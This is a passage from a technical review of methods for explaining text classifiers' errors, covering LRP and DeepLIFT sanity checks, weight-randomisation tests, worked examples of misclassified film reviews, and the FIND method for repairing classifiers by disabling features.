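Studies of current language models have often included too few errors to analyse. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared words chosen by people with words that four language models generated as explanations, and also computed LRP relevances. They found that LRP and gradient times input tend to emphasise formatting and structural tokens, which would make the highlights hard to interpret. In the sentiment task, however, they collected a model's explanations only for texts it had classified correctly.

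*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked people to predict a model's output on 20 texts from each of two datasets. Each model was right on 80 to 90 per cent of them, leaving two to four errors per dataset. These are too few texts to detect any plausible difference between explanation methods.

Another difficulty is that the correctness of each explanation is unknown in most human studies. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) sets correctness directly, though for time series instead of text. Its heatmaps overlap by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent with the part of the series that determines the class, and each participant sees heatmaps at only one of these levels before trying to predict the AI's answers.

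The same design could work for text, using errors caused by the markers that Bastings and colleagues planted. One group of readers could see the marker highlighted, another the words chosen by LRP or DeepLIFT, and a third random words. If readers who saw the marker highlighted still couldn't tell what the classifier had predicted, the same failure among readers who saw LRP's highlights would not be evidence against LRP.

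## Telling a faulty explanation from a faulty classifier

For one misclassified CD review in the guessing study, LRP and DeepLIFT highlighted "it", "bought" and a full stop. The network may have relied on these tokens, or the methods may have wrongly marked them as relevant. The highlights look equally odd in both cases, but a developer should repair the classifier in the first case and change the explanation method in the second.

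*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score each input, traces many failures to choices users never state, such as DeepLIFT's reference input. It therefore helps to write down the target class, propagation rule, treatment of biases and reference input before testing.

### Five checks, in order

| Check | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Do the relevances add up as the method promises? | The program mishandles an operation, or biases hold part of the score | The total is right, but its division among the words may be wrong |
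| Does deleting the top words lower the predicted class's score more than deleting random words? | The method misreports the network, or other words repeat the same evidence | The network responds to these words, however odd they look |
| Do the relevances change with the target class? | The explanation can't show why one class beat another | The explanation may be specific to the error |
| Do the signs and the ranking survive another neutral reference? | The choice of reference produced the result | The finding doesn't hinge on one reference |
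| Do the relevances change when the upper layers get random weights? | The method ignores layers that help choose the class | The method depends on those layers, but may still be inaccurate |

Checking the sum of the relevance scores comes first because a programming error would spoil every later check. A gap between the sum and its target value matters only if the method's rules guarantee that the two match. AttnLRP, for example, loses relevance at every softmax by design.

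Deleting words is the most useful test for telling a faulty explanation from a faulty classifier, because the classifier's response to a deletion doesn't depend on the explanation. In a short text, a tester can compare the two most relevant words with every other pair. A ten-word sentence has only 45 pairs, so the tester can delete each one and rank them by how much the classifier's score changes. If the two most relevant words rank near the top, the classifier responds to them, and the next place to look is the training data, which is how Arras and colleagues traced "henry" to the space newsgroup. If they rank in the middle, the tester should also delete any words that repeat their evidence before concluding that the explanation is faulty.

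A tester who changes the target class should compare signed relevances. In a two-class network, a word's relevance often has nearly the same size for both classes but the opposite sign, so comparing absolute values would hide a large change.

The reference check applies directly only to DeepLIFT. The last check needs more explanation, because researchers disagree about what it measures.

### Random weights in the upper layers

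In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo et al. (2018) argue that an explanation is useful for debugging only if it depends on the network's weights, because the weights hold what the network has learned. They replace trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or one layer at a time, and compare the explanations before and after.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) ran this test on image networks, using many methods that work backwards from the output. Most of the explanations hardly depended on the later layers. The researchers also replaced the target class with a random one, which tests for the same weakness. DeepLIFT did not have this weakness.

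The cause is easiest to see with LRP's positive-weights rule, also called the z⁺ or α1β0 rule, which shares out relevance among positive contributions only. Write the shares of layer $l$ as a matrix $Z_l$, in which no entry is negative. The relevance of the inputs is then a product of such matrices, applied to the relevance $R_{\text{top}}$ at the upper end:

$$R_{\text{input}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, R_{\text{top}} \;\approx\; c\,\big(\gamma^{\top} R_{\text{top}}\big)$$

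As the number of layers grows, a product of this kind typically approaches a rank-one matrix, which is a single column $c$ multiplied by a single row $\gamma^{\top}$. Multiplying $\gamma^{\top}$ by the vector passed down from the layers above gives a single number. That number can change the overall size of the explanation, but its pattern is always $c$.

A small invented network with two units, A and B, in every layer shows how quickly this can happen. The rule passes 70 per cent of A's relevance to the A in the layer below and 30 per cent to the B there. It passes 40 per cent of B's relevance to the lower A and 60 per cent to the lower B.

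| Layers passed | All relevance starts at A | All relevance starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| 1 | 70 / 30 | 40 / 60 |
| 2 | 61 / 39 | 52 / 48 |
| 4 | 57.5 / 42.5 | 56.7 / 43.3 |

After four layers, nobody could tell from the result whether the relevance had started at A or B. If A and B were the predicted and the true class, their explanations would be practically identical.

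Negative shares can prevent the two explanations from merging. Suppose the shares are 3 and −2 for A, and −1 and 2 for B. One unit of relevance starting at A becomes (3, −2) after one layer and (11, −10) after two. One unit starting at B becomes (−1, 2) and then (−5, 6). Each pair still adds up to 1, but the explanations move further apart.

### Which LRP rules the finding covers

The summary of *When Explanations Lie* lists LRP among the insensitive methods without naming a rule, so readers could easily assume the result applies to every LRP rule. The rules that converged were the positive-weights rule and α2β1, which counts positive contributions double and subtracts the negative ones. Deep Taylor Decomposition, a closely related method, also converged. The argument about non-negative matrices doesn't directly cover α2β1, because that rule can produce negative shares.

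Sixt and colleagues also tested LRP-z, which is the epsilon rule without the constant $\varepsilon$, and it did not converge. The epsilon rule, the usual one for text, is therefore not among those they found insensitive. This is consistent with the rule being nearly equal to gradient times input in ReLU networks, since the gradient depends on every layer's weights, including their signs. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule reduces to the same product if there are no biases and the reference is zero, as *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) notes, so the two exceptions can amount to the same calculation.

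The epsilon rule doesn't always protect against this, however. When every contribution to a unit is positive, it assigns the same shares of relevance as the positive-weights rule. A large $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because it only shrinks the relevance each unit passes on.

Convergence may also explain why Gu and colleagues got nearly the same heatmap for a zebra and an elephant, since they used the positive-weights rule in all but the first layer. Convolutional text classifiers are much shallower than image networks, so their heatmaps might still differ somewhat between classes even under this rule.

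### What the randomisation check can't decide

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that randomizing a model's weights should affect an explanation, but they object to ranking explanation methods by how much the explanation changes. Several of them had helped to develop LRP. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly when the upper layers were randomized. But they clearly beat gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the regions each method rated most relevant and measured the effect on the prediction.

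One reason for the conflict is that a method that produced pure noise would get a nearly perfect score in the randomisation test, because two maps of random numbers have almost nothing in common. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which raises the scores of gradient methods.

Another reason is that the network doesn't change completely. If the intact lower layers don't respond to part of an input, no layer above them can use it, and a faithful explanation should give that part zero relevance both before and after the change. Strong features also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights takes in two groups with the same number of features, and the values in one group are at least five times as large as those in the other. According to a theorem in the paper, when the stronger group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weaker group contributes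 more is at most about 6 per cent.

The three-word network illustrates the first of these effects. Its last layer gives the two features weights of 2 and −1 for the negative class. Replace them with −1 and 1, as a random draw might:

| | never | fails | engage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0 | +4 | −1.5 |
| Random weights | 0 | −2 | +1.5 |

"Never" correctly stays at zero because neither feature responds to it in this text. The two explanations have a cosine similarity of −0.96, where 1 means identical patterns and −1 means opposite ones. If we drop the signs of the scores, the similarity becomes +0.96 and the method seems to ignore the weights. Binder and colleagues likewise recommend comparing signed scores, and cite a finding that integrated gradients pass the test only when the signs are kept.

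Skip connections cause a further problem because they copy a layer's input past the layer, so randomising that layer alone may barely alter the output. In ResNet-34, an image network with skip connections, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, and LRP's explanation hardly changed. Transformers also have skip connections, so a tester should first confirm that the random weights changed the class scores.

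These objections make it unwise to rank methods by this test, but a method that gives the same explanation for every class is still inadequate. An explanation of a misclassification needs to distinguish the predicted class from the other classes.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains the insensitivity differently, arguing that these explanations show the input information the network used rather than giving each input a score. That would help explain why they can still resemble the image after the weights have changed. The paper criticises earlier theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new, and it presents image experiments against the accounts of Sixt and colleagues and of Binder and colleagues. It covers LRP's positive-weights rule, and if it is right, that rule's values shouldn't be read as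 contributions to the class score. The two accounts disagree about the cause, but both are reasons to prefer a signed rule when explaining a text classifier's errors.

There is little direct evidence from text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, applied the test to integrated gradients with BERT and the film review sentences of SST-2. Randomising the top layer alone brought the median similarity of the word scores close to zero. In an image network, however, the explanation still showed the outlines of the picture, because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixels. With text, the method adds up the numbers in each word's embedding. Kokhlikyan and colleagues think that positive and negative parts then cancel, which removes this trace of the input.

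LRP and DeepLIFT add up embedding numbers in the same way, so they may behave similarly on text. But the text experiment included neither method and averaged over only ten sentences. The correlations also varied widely between random draws. A tester should therefore use several draws, and use the result only to decide whether the explanation depends on the upper layers.

### Two misclassified film reviews

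Before examining the errors of their LSTM for film reviews, Arras and colleagues collected short phrases that the network classified as expected, such as a positive word that becomes negative after a negation. If LRP gave strange relevances for these phrases, the network would be less likely to be at fault. The table shows the average relevance for the predicted class, and each phrase represents a group of similar ones.

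| Phrase | Negation | Intensifier | Sentiment word | Number of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | +2.5 | | −1.4 | 213 |
| very good | | +1.1 | +4.5 | 347 |
| very bad | | +0.8 | +4.3 | 173 |
| not very good | +2.74 | −0.34 | −2.00 | 1,745 |

These numbers make sense because the negation supports the negative prediction, the positive word counts against it, and "very" takes the same sign as the word it strengthens. LRP can therefore detect a negation when this network uses one, at least in phrases of two or three words.

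They then altered the two misclassified sentences and recorded what the network predicted.

| Text | Predicted side |
|---|---|
| it never fails to engage us | negative (wrong) |
| engages us | positive |
| never engages us | negative |
| fails to engage us | negative |
| ecks this one off your must-see list | positive (wrong) |
| a must-see film | positive |
| neither a must-see film | negative |
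| never a must-see film | positive (wrong) |

For the first sentence, the altered versions support LRP's emphasis on "fails" over "never". The network predicts negative both with "never fails" and with "fails" alone, so "never" did not change the prediction to positive. This evidence comes from the network's predictions, not from LRP.

It isn't conclusive, because "never" could have raised the positive score considerably without changing whether the prediction was positive or negative. A more precise test would compare the class scores of "it never fails to engage us" and "it always fails to engage us". Nearly equal scores would mean that the choice of word barely affects the network's output, as LRP implies, while a large gap would mean that LRP missed an effect. Arras and colleagues' guess that "fails" outweighed "never" could be tested with a milder verb, as in "it never struggles to engage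 us". If they are right, the negation should then begin to affect the scores.

In the second sentence, "ecks" is a pun on "X", and the reviewer is crossing the film off the list. The network classified "A must-see film" alone as very positive, which fits the LRP result that "must-see" counted against the true class. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network did not capture the meaning of the words before "must-see".

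The altered versions also show that the network handles negation inconsistently, since "neither" reverses the sentiment it predicts for "a must-see film" but "never" doesn't. Arras and colleagues suspect that the network works better on constructions that appeared in its training data. Counting how often "never" comes before a noun phrase in the training sentences could test this. Replacing "ecks" with "cross" would show whether the network fails only on the pun or on the idiom itself.

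In both cases the fault more likely lies with the classifier than with the explanation, and LRP seems to have identified the right words. But the researchers chose both sentences themselves, and the edits test which words mattered, not how many points each contributed.

### Repairing the classifier

When the classifier is probably at fault, the same relevances may help to find what it learned wrongly. Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, used LRP with a linear classifier and noted that highlighted words can show why a text was misclassified and expose biases in the training set. They warned that the scores are meaningless unless the classifier is fairly accurate. This warning applies to their main aim of finding words that characterise a class. When used to explain an error, the scores of a bad linear classifier still accurately describe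 what it computed.

FIND, by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, both diagnoses and repairs a classifier. It uses LRP on the training texts to explain not the predictions of a convolutional network but each of its 30 features, and displays the phrases that activate a feature as a word cloud. Ten crowdworkers judge which class the phrases suggest. If the majority's answer doesn't match the class the feature supports in the network, FIND sets the feature's output weights to zero and retrains the rest of the last layer.

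The first experiment tested whether people could judge features this way, using a classifier of restaurant reviews trained on only 500 examples. Disabling the ten best-rated features reduced accuracy the most, and disabling the ten worst-rated features improved it slightly. In a classifier of product types, however, even the worst-rated features contained some useful information.

The next experiments used classifiers with known defects. One sorts biographies into surgeons and nurses and tends to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. The other distinguishes newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, partly by the names of frequent posters. The table gives averages over three networks per task. Lower is better for the gender gaps, which measure how unevenly the errors fall on men and women, and higher is better for F1.

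| Task and measure | Features disabled | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, gender gap in false positives | 11.3 | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Surgeon or nurse, gender gap in false negatives | 11.3 | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Christianity or atheism, F1 on newsgroup posts | 14.3 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Christianity or atheism, F1 on web pages | 14.3 | 0.731 | 0.799 |

On the religion task, the repaired networks did slightly worse on newsgroup posts, where names such as "Keith" and "Schneider" had been useful clues, but better on web pages, where those names didn't help. Testing only on data from the same source as the training data would have made the repair look harmful.

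The method also failed once, on a classifier of abusive language, where disabling the features that crowdworkers rejected increased the gender bias. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, which people had reasonably judged relevant to abuse. When a single annotator disabled every feature involving gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average, the bias fell on most measures, but F1 dropped by 4 per cent on that dataset and by 1 per cent on another. People can recognise an irrelevant feature from its phrases, but disabling a feature that mixes a good reason with a bad one removes the good reason too.

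FIND's success is only partial evidence for LRP's word relevances. In a convolutional network, the word clouds show the phrases that max-pooling selected, in a font size that reflects the feature's value, so they don't depend on how LRP divides relevance between the words of a phrase. FIND's success and Grad-CAM-Text's lead over LRP in the guessing study both suggest that a convolutional network's features are easier for people to interpret than its single-word relevances.

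The approach was less successful with LSTMs, perhaps because the word clouds did not represent their features accurately. It also becomes laborious for larger models such as BERT-base, which has 768 features before its last layer. To reduce the work, a developer could take each misclassified text and subtract each feature's relevance for the true class from its relevance for the predicted class. They could then add up the differences for each feature over all known errors and inspect only the features with the highest totals. To test the diagnosis, they could disable those features and check whether the classifier makes fewer errors on new texts.
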